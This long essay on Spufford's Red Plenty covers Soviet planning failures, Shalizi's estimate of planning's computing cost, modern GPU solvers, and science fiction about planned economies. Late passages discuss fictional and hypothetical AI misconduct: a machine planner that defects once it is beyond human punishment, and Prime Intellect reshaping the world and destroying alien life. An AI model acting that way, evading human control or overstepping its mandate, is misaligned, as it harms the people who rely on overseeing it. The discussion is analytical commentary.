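In an early test in *Red Plenty*, economists use a computer called the BESM to plan Moscow's potato deliveries. According to Foster in *Book Review*, 348 suppliers have to deliver to 215 organisations, which makes 74,820 possible pairings. Because the state fixed the price of potatoes years ago, the economists have the computer minimise total distance instead, as a rough substitute for freshness and efficiency. Foster adds that the real program ran in 1966 and that Spufford moved it to 1961 for the story.

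The economists distinguish between working "from the problem" and working "from the photograph". The potato plan is made from the photograph, because it uses deliveries as officials have reported them. Nobody has had time to visit the cold stores or ride in the trucks. Real potatoes may be frost-damaged, green or sprouting, but the computer treats them all as identical. The BESM can find the shortest routes for the reported deliveries, but a canteen may still receive rotten potatoes.

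Spufford concedes that Hayek's objection about scattered knowledge applies to the Kantorovich group as much as to Glushkov. To calculate the prices, he writes, the economists would have needed the complete information about what factories could do that Gosplan, the state planning committee, had failed for decades to collect.

### The viscose works needs a new machine

The novel also shows why Gosplan failed to collect it. Maksim Mokhov, a conscientious official there, oversees chemicals and rubber using hundreds of folders, each balancing the supply of one product against its uses. One of his worries is viscose. Arkhipov, Kosoy and Mitrenko manage a works that makes viscose yarn and tyre cord, and the cord line can't meet its target. They can find nothing wrong with the machine and have no hope of a replacement in time, so they wreck it, report an accident, and wait for Gosplan to send them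 the improved model.

Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Book Review* (2014) retells what happens next, though it describes the works as a tyre factory. Gosplan believes the story and allocates a replacement machine, but it is the same old model because the manufacturer doesn't want to make the better one. The Cato Institute's *Book Review* explains that the manufacturer would earn less for the better machine because the state prices such equipment mainly by weight, and the better machine is lighter.

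In an invented example, the old model weighs 20 tonnes, the new one weighs 15, and the price is 5,000 roubles a tonne, so they sell for 100,000 and 75,000 roubles. A manufacturer with a sales target of 3 million roubles can meet it with 30 old machines or 40 new ones, so it will build the old ones. Kantorovich's prices would reverse this incentive. If the country is short of tyre cord and the new machine makes 50% more of it than the old one, the new machine should be worth about 50% more, whatever it weighs.

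Historical accounts support the general pattern. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016), which draws on Michael Ellman's 1973 study of Soviet planning, describes mills whose targets for steel tubes were set by the tonne. They preferred thick tubes, which were easier to make, and thin ones were always scarce. To get more resources, managers routinely lied about their capacity. When planners working by hand raised a target, they usually raised the immediate suppliers' targets too, but not those of the suppliers' suppliers, so factories stood idle for lack of parts. Spufford also used Ellman's book, so the two accounts aren't independent. Wrecking a machine goes far beyond lying about capacity, and the sabotage looks like Spufford's dramatic extension of a common habit.

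Factories in the planned economy of *Red Plenty* employ Chekuskin, a *tolkach* or "pusher", to find somebody who will sell to them. He explains to a naive executive that salesmen once had to talk people into buying, but now the sellers are the reluctant ones. He trades favours between enterprises, and Scialabba recalls him buying scavenged copper pipe from gangsters in a bathhouse. Kantorovich already has the same problem in 1938, when he tries to think who might know somebody with a pair of shoes.

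Chekuskin calls himself a "servant of the Plan", as Current Affairs' *The Quest for Red Plenty* (2022) recounts, and many factories would indeed stop without him. But he gets parts to the factories with the best connections, which may not be the ones the plan needs most. His power, like Sabul's on Anarres, is informal, and it protects him less than he thinks. He knows too many important people for a policeman to arrest him, so the policeman beats him and leaves him in the snow. Spufford admits that he had trouble finding sources for how a fixer and an honest manager would have talked, so the explanations in this chapter are partly his own.

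### The price of meat and the price of machines

In June 1962, the government raised food prices. According to Foster, the rise took effect in the southern city of Novocherkassk on the same day as higher production quotas at the locomotive works, because two planning bodies had made their decisions separately. The planners had also classified Novocherkassk as a college town and supplied it with food accordingly, although forty thousand people lived and worked in its industrial zone. Workers marched with signs demanding meat, butter and pay. Troops fired on them, killing 26 people and wounding 87. The Soviet press didn't report the shooting for thirty years.

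Spufford tells this true story through Volodya, an invented young propagandist who watches in horror. The episode gives readers reason to expect caution when Emil goes to a government dacha in 1965 to argue for his prices. Alexei Kosygin, the premier, is preparing a reform that will give managers more reason to care about profit, and Emil wants the prices to change as well. Kosygin's aide asks whether this isn't simply a market. Emil says no, the prices would "represent genuine social utility", and adds that the software is ready. Kosygin calls the idea pretty but "not practical".

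Telling factories to pursue profit without changing prices could easily make things worse. If the state still paid for machines by the tonne, a manufacturer told to earn as much as possible would have one more reason to build heavy ones. But Emil's proposal was much riskier for Kosygin, because prices that reflect scarcity have to change. Some factories would turn out to be worthless, and some goods would become more expensive.

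Historians broadly confirm the retreat but not always Spufford's explanation. Baydakov and Mau, in *Three attempts at market reform of the Soviet economy*, treat the 1965 reform, like those of the 1920s and 1980s, as a real attempt to introduce market methods. The state revised wholesale prices in 1967, but Orekhovsky (2021), in *State Control over Prices in the USSR*, argues that officials kept control of prices until 1991 largely because of how Soviet economists thought about value. This explanation gives ideas a bigger role than the dacha scene does. The optimisers had modest success where they were able to apply their methods, as in steel. But *Optimizing things in the USSR* reports that officials kept inefficient cement plants open for political reasons after calculations showed they should close.

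### Who the plan was for

In *Red Plenty*, people rule, and the BESM computer only calculates what they ask it to. Unlike Asimov's Multivac, it has no wishes. The problem of aligning the planner therefore concerns the people who set the goals, and Spufford has a low opinion of most of them. The Soviet state was supposed to be run by philosopher kings, wise men who held absolute power for everyone's good. But Spufford argues that the system promoted those who were "best at getting along in a tyranny", not those who were most devoted to its aims. He thinks this ruined the theory before Hayek's problem of knowledge arose.

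Spufford distinguishes between the Soviet leaders. In a passage that Slate Star Codex Abridged quotes, Stalin is a gangster who believed he was a social scientist, Khrushchev is a gangster who hoped he was one, and their successors were "only pretending". Khrushchev sincerely wants people to have better food, flats and football matches, and he believes a graph he has seen proves they will. He has the best intentions towards consumers of any planner in the book, but troops shot people for demanding meat while he was in power.

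Ordinary people had no way to change the goal, and by the end hardly anyone could stop a factory. Spufford, quoted in the same review, writes that Soviet industry had "no effective stop signals except ruthless commands from above". Once the leaders no longer cared to give such commands, industry kept turning good materials into things nobody wanted. A market would have closed many of these factories, and so would Kantorovich's prices if the rulers had been willing to follow them.

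Better rulers might not have been enough either. In his reply to the seminar, Spufford imagines that the calculations work perfectly and the planners faithfully pursue a goal everybody has chosen. He asks why people who dislike being at the mercy of markets would enjoy being at the mercy of the few who understand the plan. Emil would probably answer that his prices leave the details to local managers. But the managers would still have to take those prices on trust, as Byerley took Silver's word about the Machines.

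The Kantorovich of 1938 believes that he lives in the only country governed by reason, and that he only has to persuade "the appropriate authorities" to listen. He has also noticed that older scientists and plant managers keep disappearing at night, and that anxious people in their twenties have replaced them.

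## Can a whole economy be computed? The argument over Red Plenty since 2012

In May 2012 Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote an essay for the online seminar on *Red Plenty* in which he asked whether Kantorovich's method could have planned the Soviet economy even if the authorities had listened to him. Farrell (2020), in *Five Books*, mentions an essay in The Economist's Christmas issue that drew on both the novel and Shalizi's piece. Part of Shalizi's argument is about computing time, and better solvers have since made much of that part outdated. The rest is about who decides what the plan should aim at, a question that faster computing doesn't affect.

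### A thousand years for one plan

The work needed to solve a linear programming problem depends on the number of variables, n, which are the quantities the planner has to choose, and on the number of constraints, m, such as limits on timber or machine time. It also depends on ε, the error the planner will accept. In 2012 the fastest methods with a known guarantee were interior-point methods, which cut through the middle of the set of possible plans instead of moving from corner to corner. Shalizi gives the number of arithmetic steps they need as proportional to

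(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε).

If constraints multiply as fast as variables, the work grows as n^3.5. A thousand times as many variables therefore take 1,000^3.5, or roughly 30 billion, times as much work. His estimate for the Soviet Union goes like this:

1. Good commercial software could solve a problem with 12 or 13 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer. He generously assumes that it takes one second.
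2. The economist Alec Nove wrote that the Soviet Union of 1983 had 12 million identifiably different products, down to types of ball bearing and sizes of brown shoe. If the plan only had to list products, one second would do.
3. But a winter coat in Smolensk doesn't keep anyone warm in Moscow, so the planner has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With 1,000 places, which he thinks is a very low figure, there are 12 billion variables.
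4. The computer then needs about 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years, to draw up one plan.

A rougher plan would hardly help, because the work depends only logarithmically on the error. Accepting an error of 1 percent instead of 0.01 percent would only halve the work.

In *Red Plenty*, Emil's group laughs at Glushkov's all-knowing computer because they only want to calculate prices. Shalizi replies that, as far as anyone knows, the best prices are as hard to compute as the best plan. To find the shadow price of timber, the planner has to know what the best plan would do with one more unit of it. He allows that an undiscovered shortcut might exist.

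He also considers splitting the economy into parts and giving each to its own processor. This would save an enormous amount of time if the parts were independent, but every industry uses labour, and an hour spent on coats is not available for trams. If the processors ignored such connections, each would behave much like a firm, and their mismatched plans would look much like the anarchy of the market. Trade between pairs of people can approach balanced prices in a time that grows only as n², according to a paper by Robert Axtell that he cites. A thousandfold increase in n then takes a million times the work instead of 30 billion times. But such an economy is a market rather than a planned one, and the outcome depends on who happens to trade with whom first.

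Fixed costs make the problem even harder. Linear programming assumes that if two plans are possible, so is any mixture of them. This works for nappies and towels but not for the flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which needs a crew and a runway however few people are on board. A solver might recommend 0.3 of a flight, which can't be scheduled. With 40 routes that either run or don't, there are 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion, and each further route doubles the number. No known general method is sure to find the best combination without the amount of work growing explosively. Shalizi points out that fixed costs also undermine economists' proofs that markets are efficient, because such costs lead to monopolies.

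He estimated that if computers kept doubling in speed at their historical rate, they would become 30 billion times faster in about half a century. If the real problem was a million times larger than Nove's list, rather than a thousand times, the necessary speedup would take just over a century. He said he would eagerly read a novel by Banks or MacLeod in which planning became possible in the early 22nd century, but he didn't take it seriously as a forecast.

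### Thirty-two minutes for 34 goods

Theorists have since lowered the exponent to about 2.37. With that exponent, the thousandfold increase requires 13 million times the work, and computing the plan takes five months. But the proof relies on a way of multiplying matrices that nobody uses in practice, and the practical gains came from elsewhere.

Interior-point methods have to solve a large system of equations at each step, which can take a huge amount of memory. First-order methods avoid this. The best known of them is a solver called PDLP, which works roughly as follows:

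1. Start with any plan and any prices for the scarce inputs.
2. Make more of each product whose score exceeds the cost of its inputs at those prices, and less of each product whose score falls short.
3. Raise the price of every input that the plan overuses, and lower the price of every input it leaves over.
4. Repeat, often thousands of times.

This is very close to Lange's trial and error, carried out inside a computer before anyone has made anything. Unlike Lange's rounds, PDLP sets prices using both the current plan and the direction in which it is changing, which keeps the plan and prices from cycling without settling. It also finds the plan and the prices together, which fits Shalizi's point that the prices are no easier to find than the plan.

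Experts long doubted that first-order methods could solve general problems accurately, according to *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025), which now counts them among the contenders. The practical standard in *PDLP* (2025) is a plan that stays within its limits to a tight tolerance and scores close to the best possible, found without enormous amounts of memory. The method mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, which suits graphics processors (GPUs) because these chips do many simple sums at once.

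In *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026) spread a single problem over many GPUs, so that no machine has to hold all of it. One test problem, with 1.185 billion variables, puts a lower limit on the length of a tour of 100 million stars. Their program solved it in just under ten minutes on eight GPUs, while an earlier study had needed 21 hours on ordinary processors. Their largest problem has 13.6 billion variables, more than the Soviet plan that was supposed to take a thousand years to compute, and took about 32 minutes on 76 GPUs.

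That comparison is too kind to planners. The problem is artificial, and covers the shipping of 34 goods, each from 20,000 factories to 20,000 warehouses:

34 × 20,000 × 20,000 = 13.6 billion possible shipments.

The problem has only about 2 million constraints, whereas a Soviet plan would need one for every good in every place, or 12 billion. The number of constraints can matter more than the number of variables. A related problem with 8 billion variables but fifty times as many constraints took nearly eight times as long, though it ran on only 12 GPUs. The solver failed on a problem of locating hidden heat sources from temperature readings, which has 31.6 million variables, less than three times the number of items on Nove's list.

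A fairer estimate starts from the number of inputs each product needs. Suppose there is one way to make each product in each place, and it takes 20 inputs. Counting the product itself, the table has 21 entries for each of 12 billion variables. That makes 252 billion entries, about six times as many as in the 32-minute problem. If the work in each round rises in proportion and the number of rounds stays at 4,600, computing the plan would take a little over three hours. If it needs 935,000 rounds, as an easier version of the heat problem did, it would take about four weeks.

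Both figures hold only if the planners can buy enough extra GPUs to hold the table, and if the GPUs lose no more time to exchanging results than before. They leave out fixed costs, transport and alternative methods of production. If every good could travel from any of the 1,000 places to any other, the shipments alone would add some 12 trillion variables. Nobody has solved a realistic plan of this size, so the estimate could be wrong by a large factor. But a thousand years is no longer a reasonable guess. Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, had already told his critics that the computing difficulty was one of scale, not principle.

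### Coal for steel and steel for coal

Those critics also objected that, regardless of hardware, a bound that covers every possible problem may greatly overstate the work. Real economies are *sparse*, meaning that each product uses only a few others directly. A chair needs wood, glue and screws, but not most of the other products on Nove's list. A full table of 12 million products by 12 million inputs has 144 trillion entries, but if each product uses 20 inputs, only 240 million of them are nonzero.

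The computer scientist Paul Cockshott had made this case in a 1990 paper, *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*. He granted that the computation needed for linear programming grows faster than the number of industries, and that socialist planners had poor data, so he looked for a method that needed less computation. In an example with two goods, a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel, and the country wants 100 tonnes of steel beyond what the mines use. Making that steel takes 50 tonnes of coal, mining the coal takes 5 more tonnes of steel, making those 5 tonnes takes another 2.5 tonnes of coal, and so on. Each addition to the steel figure is a twentieth of the one before, so the total soon settles at about 105.3 tonnes. With n products and k inputs each, one round takes about k × n steps, and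 a few dozen rounds are usually enough.

Shalizi accepted the calculation, whose basic method dates from the early 19th century, but denied that it was planning. The calculation requires somebody to have already decided how much of everything to produce, and to have chosen a single method of producing each thing, with inputs in fixed proportions. Kantorovich's problem at the Plywood Trust was to choose between machines, and Cockshott's method assumes that choice has already been made. Telling planners to use the most efficient method doesn't help, because one method may save coal and another labour, and which is more efficient depends on what coal and labour are worth. Shalizi wrote that it was "preposterously optimistic" to think the calculation was the hard part.

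He was right about the 1990 paper, but sparsity has turned out to matter more than his reply suggests. PDLP does choose between methods, and it benefits from sparsity in the same way, because it skips the zeros in every round. Shalizi also doubted that many processors could share the work easily, and sparsity doesn't guarantee that they can. Deza and colleagues ran 4,000 rounds of a Mediterranean shipping problem in 107 seconds on one GPU and 113 seconds on four, because the four spent so long exchanging results. On another problem, they let each GPU skip the constraints that didn't concern it. By their model, this removed 93 percent of the communication, but the solver ran only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

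In *Against Hayek*, Cockshott and Cottrell (2007) had already moved from defending planning to criticising Hayek, describing prices as a telecommunications system that loses information. Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, proposes an automated system that plans for individual factories and citizens instead of whole sectors. His experiments suggest that planning 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods would be trivial on ordinary hardware. That would be enough for a large company, but it is less than half of one percent of the number of products Nove cited.

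### What a faster solver cannot mend

All these calculations start with a table of what each factory can do, and if the table is false, even a perfect solver will produce a bad plan. Lying is a bigger problem than honest mistakes. Suppose that 100 factories can each make 1,000 pairs of shoes. If their reports are wrong by up to 5 percent in either direction, most of the errors cancel out and the total comes close to 100,000. But if every manager understates his capacity by 10 percent to get an easier target, the planner sees 90,000, and averaging the reports won't reveal the shortfall. Shalizi says there is no good mathematical way to deal with lying. The Soviet state made the problem worse by also censoring research on how the economy was actually doing, as *Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century* (2024) notes. The same history reports that years of work on tables of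 inputs and outputs had quite modest practical results.

Conditions also change while people carry out the plan. The best plan for the plywood works left no machine hour or timber to spare, so one broken machine would have made it impossible. *Input-output analysis with a sphere packing approach* (2026) addresses this weakness by looking for plans that keep some distance from the limits, and for the range of final demands within which the economy stays in balance and national output stays near its maximum. This is sensible, but it protects only against surprises of roughly the size the planner allowed for. It doesn't help with products nobody has invented yet, because they have no row in the table.

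*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with two kinds of market in simulated economies of 150 sectors. Welfare loss, the score used, adds up unmet needs, inequality, poor quality, corruption and other faults. The planner did better than both markets in all fifteen simulated worlds, with an average loss of 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for an improved one.

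The same paper explains why this is not evidence that planning works better. The planner knows which inputs each sector needs, while the simulated firms ignore inputs entirely. In a typical simulated world, about 41 percent of the sectors have no firm. The evaluator sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero by assumption, and treats innovation as a penalty that depends on outside shocks, so neither side can invent anything. In a separate test of honesty, reporters lost by exaggerating, but only because the penalties suited the one kind of exaggeration the simulation included, and real managers would look for another kind. Fernández Salguero concludes that a fair test would give the planner and the firms the same technology and the same limits on information, and nobody seems to have run one yet.

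### Twelve billion weights

Even with a fast enough computer and truthful managers, the planner can't start until somebody supplies the objective function. Shalizi considers this problem at least as serious as the computing time. The function needs a weight for every good in every place, to determine how many towels in Smolensk are worth one lab coat in Moscow. A person setting one weight a second, without sleep, would need about 380 years to set all 12 billion. In practice, planners would invent most of the weights or generate them by some arbitrary rule.

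A company avoids this problem because it can aim for profit, and it learns what an extra towel is worth from what customers pay. A whole economy can't do the same, since the planners would be calculating profit from prices they had set themselves. Kantorovich's fixed mix of goods doesn't avoid the problem either, because somebody still has to decide that the mix should be, say, three nappies to every towel.

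Banks wanted citizens to take part in every stage of the plan, but they could vote only on summaries, because no one can compare two lists of 12 billion numbers. If they voted for 10 percent more clothing, the planning staff could supply winter coats for Smolensk or evening dresses for Moscow, and either would fulfil the vote exactly. Shalizi accepts that voters wouldn't understand every consequence, because nobody who makes a complicated decision does. He is disturbed that the staff, in filling in the details, would be making choices about values that look like technical work. A dictator would have the same problem, since one person would also have to delegate the details. If nobody settles the weights openly, Shalizi expects officials to settle them by bargaining and favouritism, as they do at Gosplan in the novel.

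Some of Shalizi's critics suggested a partial solution, in which everyone gets tokens to spend on consumer goods and the planners infer the weights from what people buy. Shalizi replied that he couldn't see how exchanging tokens for goods differs from a market. Perhaps it doesn't, but Lange had already accepted markets for consumer goods, and a socialist who does the same still has the rest of the economy to plan. Token spending would give planners a fair idea of what coats are worth to people, but a much poorer idea of the value of a railway that won't open for ten years, or of clean air, which people don't buy individually. Planners would still have to set the weights for such things themselves, and although there would be fewer than 12 billion of them, they would be very hard to set.

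People also need a way to object once they see the results. They may have misjudged what they wanted, or got what they wanted and disliked living with it, and no plan works out exactly. In a market, unsold coats pile up and the manufacturer notices without anyone complaining. Even Trotsky, whom Shalizi quotes, said that supply and demand have to check the plan. Shalizi thinks some other kind of feedback might work as well, but wrote that nobody had proposed one. When a reader suggested website ratings, he answered that they work best for songs and software, where another copy costs almost nothing. With tomatoes, haircuts or tractors, a producer who learns that people want more also needs the resources and an incentive to make more.

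Shalizi does not trust the market's scoring either. If a rich man offers 50 roubles for a tin of caviar and a poor family can offer 5 for bread, the caviar counts ten times as much, however hungry the family is. This is also an objective function, and Shalizi calls its values "not pretty". He blames gross inequality more than exchange, and argues that markets would reflect people's needs much better if everyone had roughly the same amount to spend. He adds that most people in market economies already work in organisations that plan. He prefers a mixture of planning where the goal is clear and the data are good, public services, and markets among people of similar means.

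He makes one exception, which matches the Culture. If the economy can produce all the beets people can eat and all the coats they can wear, with resources to spare, every shadow price falls to zero. Someone still has to send the materials to the right factories, but people can take what they like and nobody has to weigh beets against coats. He finds nothing contradictory in this, provided that machines or volunteers do all the work. If even one good is scarce, though, people may fight over it, as they do over tickets to Ziller's concert.

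### Spufford's reply

Spufford welcomed the essay and said it would have saved him months, if not years, of clumsy thinking. He had wanted to know whether anyone could plausibly imagine Banks's Minds running a world of plenty on millions of linear equations. He left the mathematics to others and was glad that Cockshott had joined the discussion. But he already suspected that optimal allocation, even if possible, solves the wrong problem. He also thought the Soviet record offers little evidence about whether optimal planning could work, because nobody there ever tried more than a fragment of it. The record may offer some evidence about timing, since Soviet planners coped with the information that early industrialisation required, when there were fewer kinds of goods, and failed later, when there were many more. General arguments that all planning must fail don't easily explain that difference.

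Spufford's other worry was political. Shalizi's patient mixture of markets and planning is safer than the old dream, but Spufford doubted that crowds would march under the banner "Watch out for the convexity constraints". He thought people have to keep imagining something better than what exists, as the Soviet economists did, but must also count its costs honestly, which he said is "notoriously hard to do, of course, without reliable prices".

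## Science fiction on plans and markets after the Soviet collapse

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and many people thought this settled the argument about planning. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) write that for over a generation the collapse discredited central planning and the abolition of private property, although the hope of achieving socialism's ends survived. Many socialists came to accept Mises's argument too. *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data* quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who admitted in his last book that "we do not know how to design the machinery" of socialism. The Strugatskys could leave the economics of communism in the background in 1962, but a novelist who imagined a planned future in the 1990s had to expect readers to believe that it couldn't work.

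### A plan hidden in the market

Ken MacLeod, the friend who posted Banks's essay on the Culture, took the objection more seriously than Banks did. According to *Anarchies, States, and Utopias*, a Reason interview from about 2000, he was an active Trotskyist in the 1970s and early 1980s and then spent some time in the British Communist Party. In a 2015 *Response* to essays about his books, MacLeod recalls that he came across the calculation argument in the 1970s and kept thinking about it. In the 1980s he read socialist versions of it by Alec Nove and Geoff Hodgson, which helped him make sense of the fall of the Eastern bloc.

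Ken MacLeod was writing his first novel, *The Star Fraction* (1995), during the Soviet collapse. In an introduction to the American edition, MacLeod (2008) sets Mises's argument against socialism beside Marx's theory that technology outruns law and custom until society breaks down and reorganises itself. He saw no reason why both couldn't be right: "What if capitalism is unstable, and socialism is impossible?"

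*The Star Fraction* is set in the 2040s, in a Britain that has split into tiny states. A socialist programmer has hidden a program called the Black Plan in software that everyone uses, and it secretly moves money and goods through the markets to supply a rebel army. Because the Black Plan buys from ordinary firms, it can use their prices, so Mises's objection doesn't apply. The objection would matter only if the rebels won and abolished the market that the Plan depends on. The greatest danger in the book is an artificial intelligence. Publishers Weekly's review describes the heroes' struggle against it as it threatens to act as a doomsday machine.

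MacLeod says that as far as he knows there was never a Black Plan, but there were "Black Planners". These were old comrades who understood computers, accepted the market-socialist criticism of planning, and set out to influence socialist administrations, first in London and eventually in China. He is at least half joking. He is more serious about what he calls black planning, which is allocation without a market inside capitalism. A character in *The Stone Canal* (1996) points out that big companies plan their production while everything is officially for sale, much as the East had a black market under its official plan. MacLeod thinks that black planning combined with democracy and liberty would be socialism, or something like it. A follower of Mises would reply that those companies buy their steel at market prices and could not plan well without them.

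In *The Star Fraction*, MacLeod also hints at a link between Mises's argument and the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese messages. His answers make sense to people outside, but he understands none of them. MacLeod got the idea from a television documentary about Gosplan, which looked to him like such a room, where officials processed incoming papers by rule and sent out other papers, with no necessary connection to the real world. He leaves it to others to decide whether the comparison has merit. It seems only half right, because the market works even though Hayek's tin users don't understand why tin has become more expensive. Gosplan lacked the connection to the world, and even a planner who understood everything on the papers would have been working from false reports.

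### Thirty billion people and a statue of Mises

In *The Cassini Division* (1998), from the same series, the people of Earth and the inner solar system now live in the Solar Union, which has no money. Shalizi's short, delighted review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* (1999), gives the Union's population as thirty billion. Ericson (1998), in a piece also titled *The Cassini Division*, calls the Union anarcho-socialist and mentions a few people on Earth who refuse to cooperate with it. The Union uses mechanical computers for its calculations because hostile minds near Jupiter infect electronic ones with viruses. A reviewer quoted in the Mises Institute's *Mises Mentioned in Science Fiction* enjoyed finding a statue of Mises in the Central Planning Committee's building.

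MacLeod didn't claim to have an answer, and the statue, though a good joke, doesn't provide one. He told *Reason* that he wasn't sure whether a non-market economy was viable and hadn't seen new evidence that it was. In *Socialism on one planet*, written for the Socialist Party of Great Britain, he makes the case for a moneyless world as strongly as he can. He argues that humanity can already produce enough for everyone, but that production for exchange can't turn gradually into production for use. No single country can abolish it alone, because nearly everything is produced through a worldwide division of labour, so most people in the world would have to agree to end it within a few years of each other. He then gives his reasons for never joining the party, including "I don't entirely understand how non-market socialism could work". He wrote in 2015 that in practice he supports a very moderate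 social democracy.

He gives much more thought to why people in the Union behave well. Banks relied on kind machines and the Strugatskys on Teachers, but he relies on the "true knowledge", a philosophy worked out by bonded labourers whose camp library held only Marx, Darwin, Nietzsche and a few other nineteenth-century writers. According to this philosophy, might makes right, "good" means good for us, and people should work together when their interests coincide and fight when they don't. Shalizi (2015), in *The free development of each is the condition of the war*, doesn't accept it, but he thinks evolutionary game theory supports something close to it.

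His example is a pair of bandits, Alice and Babur. If they cooperate on a raid, each takes $1,000. If one turns on a loyal partner, the traitor gets $2,000 and the partner loses $500. If both turn, they get nothing. Now suppose that after every raid there is a probability p that they will have another, and that neither will ever work with a traitor again. Treachery brings $2,000 once. Loyalty brings, on average,

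$1,000 ÷ (1 − p),

which is $10,000 if p is 0.9 and only $1,250 if p is 0.2. Loyalty pays when p is at least one half. Shalizi adds the unpleasant part, which is that the villagers they rob don't come into the sum at all. He also fears that rulers would find the true knowledge more useful than the ruled, since a ruler who believed it would never make a concession out of pity.

The Fast Folk, the minds near Jupiter, descend from people who left their bodies behind and made themselves vastly more intelligent. Ellen May Ngwethu, whose military unit guards the Union against them, wants to destroy them. Mary-Lou Smith, a delegate of the Union's council, asks her why greater power should make beings less good, and argues that all beings with minds should work together if they can. Shalizi thinks Smith has the stronger argument, unless Ngwethu can wipe out the Fast Folk.

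In the novel, the Fast Folk cheat as soon as they can. Farrell (2015), in *Rationalism and the True Knowledge*, gives two reasons to expect this. First, the Fast Folk die or turn into new beings so quickly that later punishment hardly matters to them, so their p is close to zero. Second, they are about to become far stronger than humans, and a promise from someone who will soon be beyond punishment isn't credible, even if both sides would gain from it now. The second reason applies to any machine planner that becomes far more powerful than the people it plans for. Asimov's Machines might have been perfectly reliable while people could still unplug them, but that would have been no evidence of how they would behave later.

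Farrell assumes that the strong party is selfish. But he also notes that Ngwethu's unit could seize power in the Union and doesn't, and he calls its members "part-time altruists". So the strong can restrain themselves, but whether they do depends on what they want, and incentives can't guarantee it.

*Reason*'s interviewer observed that *The Sky Road* (1999), the last book of the series, seems to suggest that an artificial intelligence guides the Union as well, which few readers had noticed. MacLeod agreed, and said that *The Cassini Division* is about "a war of one artificial intelligence against its rivals". Everyone in the Union argues about whether to trust the machines at Jupiter without asking about the one that guides them.

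### A market without people and a machine that grants wishes

Charles Stross, another Scottish-based writer, reversed the usual worry in *Accelerando* (2005), which follows three generations of the Macx family through the twenty-first century and beyond. Early on, Manfred Macx uses software to set up companies faster than any lawyer could follow. The descendants of such automated companies become intelligent, trade with one another, and take apart the inner planets to build more computers. Their system, Economics 2.0, no longer needs money as people know it, because it works directly with models of what each trader wants. People who want to take part must alter their minds so drastically that little of the human remains, and most people flee towards Saturn.

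Stross accepts nearly all of Mises and Hayek's argument. The market in *Accelerando* calculates much better than the human one, but nobody chose its goal and nobody can change it. Shalizi's complaint about caviar and bread is enough to explain what goes wrong. A market weighs people's wants by what they can pay. Suppose people and automated companies start with one unit of wealth each, and people's wealth grows by 2 percent a year while the companies' doubles. After ten years the people have about 1.22 units and the companies 1,024, which leaves people with roughly 0.1 percent of the buying power. If the companies want Mercury for raw material, they will outbid everyone who would like to keep it, even if prices are perfectly accurate. The market is therefore a misaligned machine in the same sense as EPICAC, although it has no headquarters.

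Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, which he wrote in 1994 and put online in 2002, is about a computer built to obey Asimov's Three Laws. Prime Intellect discovers a physical effect that lets it rearrange matter at any distance. It first cures hospital patients, because the First Law forbids it to let them die, and soon it has abolished death and rebuilt the universe so that it can give anyone anything. The First Law is enough to lead to this, without the Zeroth Law, once the machine has the power to prevent all harm.

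The book has no calculation problem because Prime Intellect supplies whatever people wish for, so nothing has to be economised. Caroline, who was very old and dying when it rescued her, spends the following centuries arranging violent deaths for herself, and it brings her back each time. She can have anything she asks for but has no reason to ask. She also learns that Prime Intellect got rid of the alien life it found, since the Laws protect only humans. Bogdanov had the same worry about outsiders, but this planner is far more powerful. In the end she and the computer's inventor convince it that it has been harming people. It can't resolve the contradiction and breaks down, and the two of them wake up in a wilderness. Like Bakst, they correct the planner by ending it, and nobody else has a say in the decision.

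The setting makes Williams's case against comfort look stronger than it is. Caroline's misery is extreme, and she is one person among billions, many of whom seem to be enjoying themselves. Yudkowsky's complaint that the Culture's Minds leave people nothing important to do doesn't depend on anyone being miserable.

### The solar system's plan in under a second

The American novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, who had named a character after Bogdanov, describes computed planning directly in *2312* (2012). In a short extract between chapters, he explains how the space settlements run their economy. They began by copying Mondragon, a group of cooperatives in the Basque Country. They forecast everyone's needs each year, and a single program keeps account of everything from mining to recycling. People first settle the policy questions in a fierce political contest. A quantum computer then works out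 the year's plan for the whole solar system in less than a second, the speed Lange had promised in 1967.

Robinson gives the system two nicknames. One honours Michael Albert and Robin Hahnel, who proposed an economy in which councils of workers and consumers negotiate the plan. The other, the "Spuffordized Soviet cybernetic model", refers to *Red Plenty*, published within the previous two years. Robinson's novel came out in the same month as Shalizi's essay and reads almost like an attempt to avoid its objections. Robinson's quantum computer eliminates the thousand years of computing time, though nobody knows whether a real one could. He leaves the plan's goal to politics, as Shalizi said it should be, but he doesn't explain how a political contest could set a weight for every coat in every town.

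The plot of *2312* also concerns quantum computers. Investigators suspect that some of them, in bodies that pass for human, were involved in an attack on a city on Mercury. The characters worry much more about what these machines want than about the machine that draws up the plan, although it is also a quantum computer.

Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future* (2020) is set closer to the present and is more cautious. His characters briefly discuss the idea that computers could now do the market's calculating, but the plot depends on a price. Central banks issue a carbon coin for each tonne of carbon kept out of the atmosphere. If a coin is worth $100, an oilfield owner who would make $60 a tonne by pumping leaves the oil in the ground, while one who would make $150 keeps pumping until the coin is worth more than that. The banks never have to learn what either field is worth. This is a sensible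 reply to Hayek, because it changes one price and leaves the scattered knowledge with the people who have it. It is hardly a planned economy, though, and the price is controlled by unelected central bankers, whom the head of the ministry spends much of the book trying to persuade.

### Sensors, workshops and assemblies

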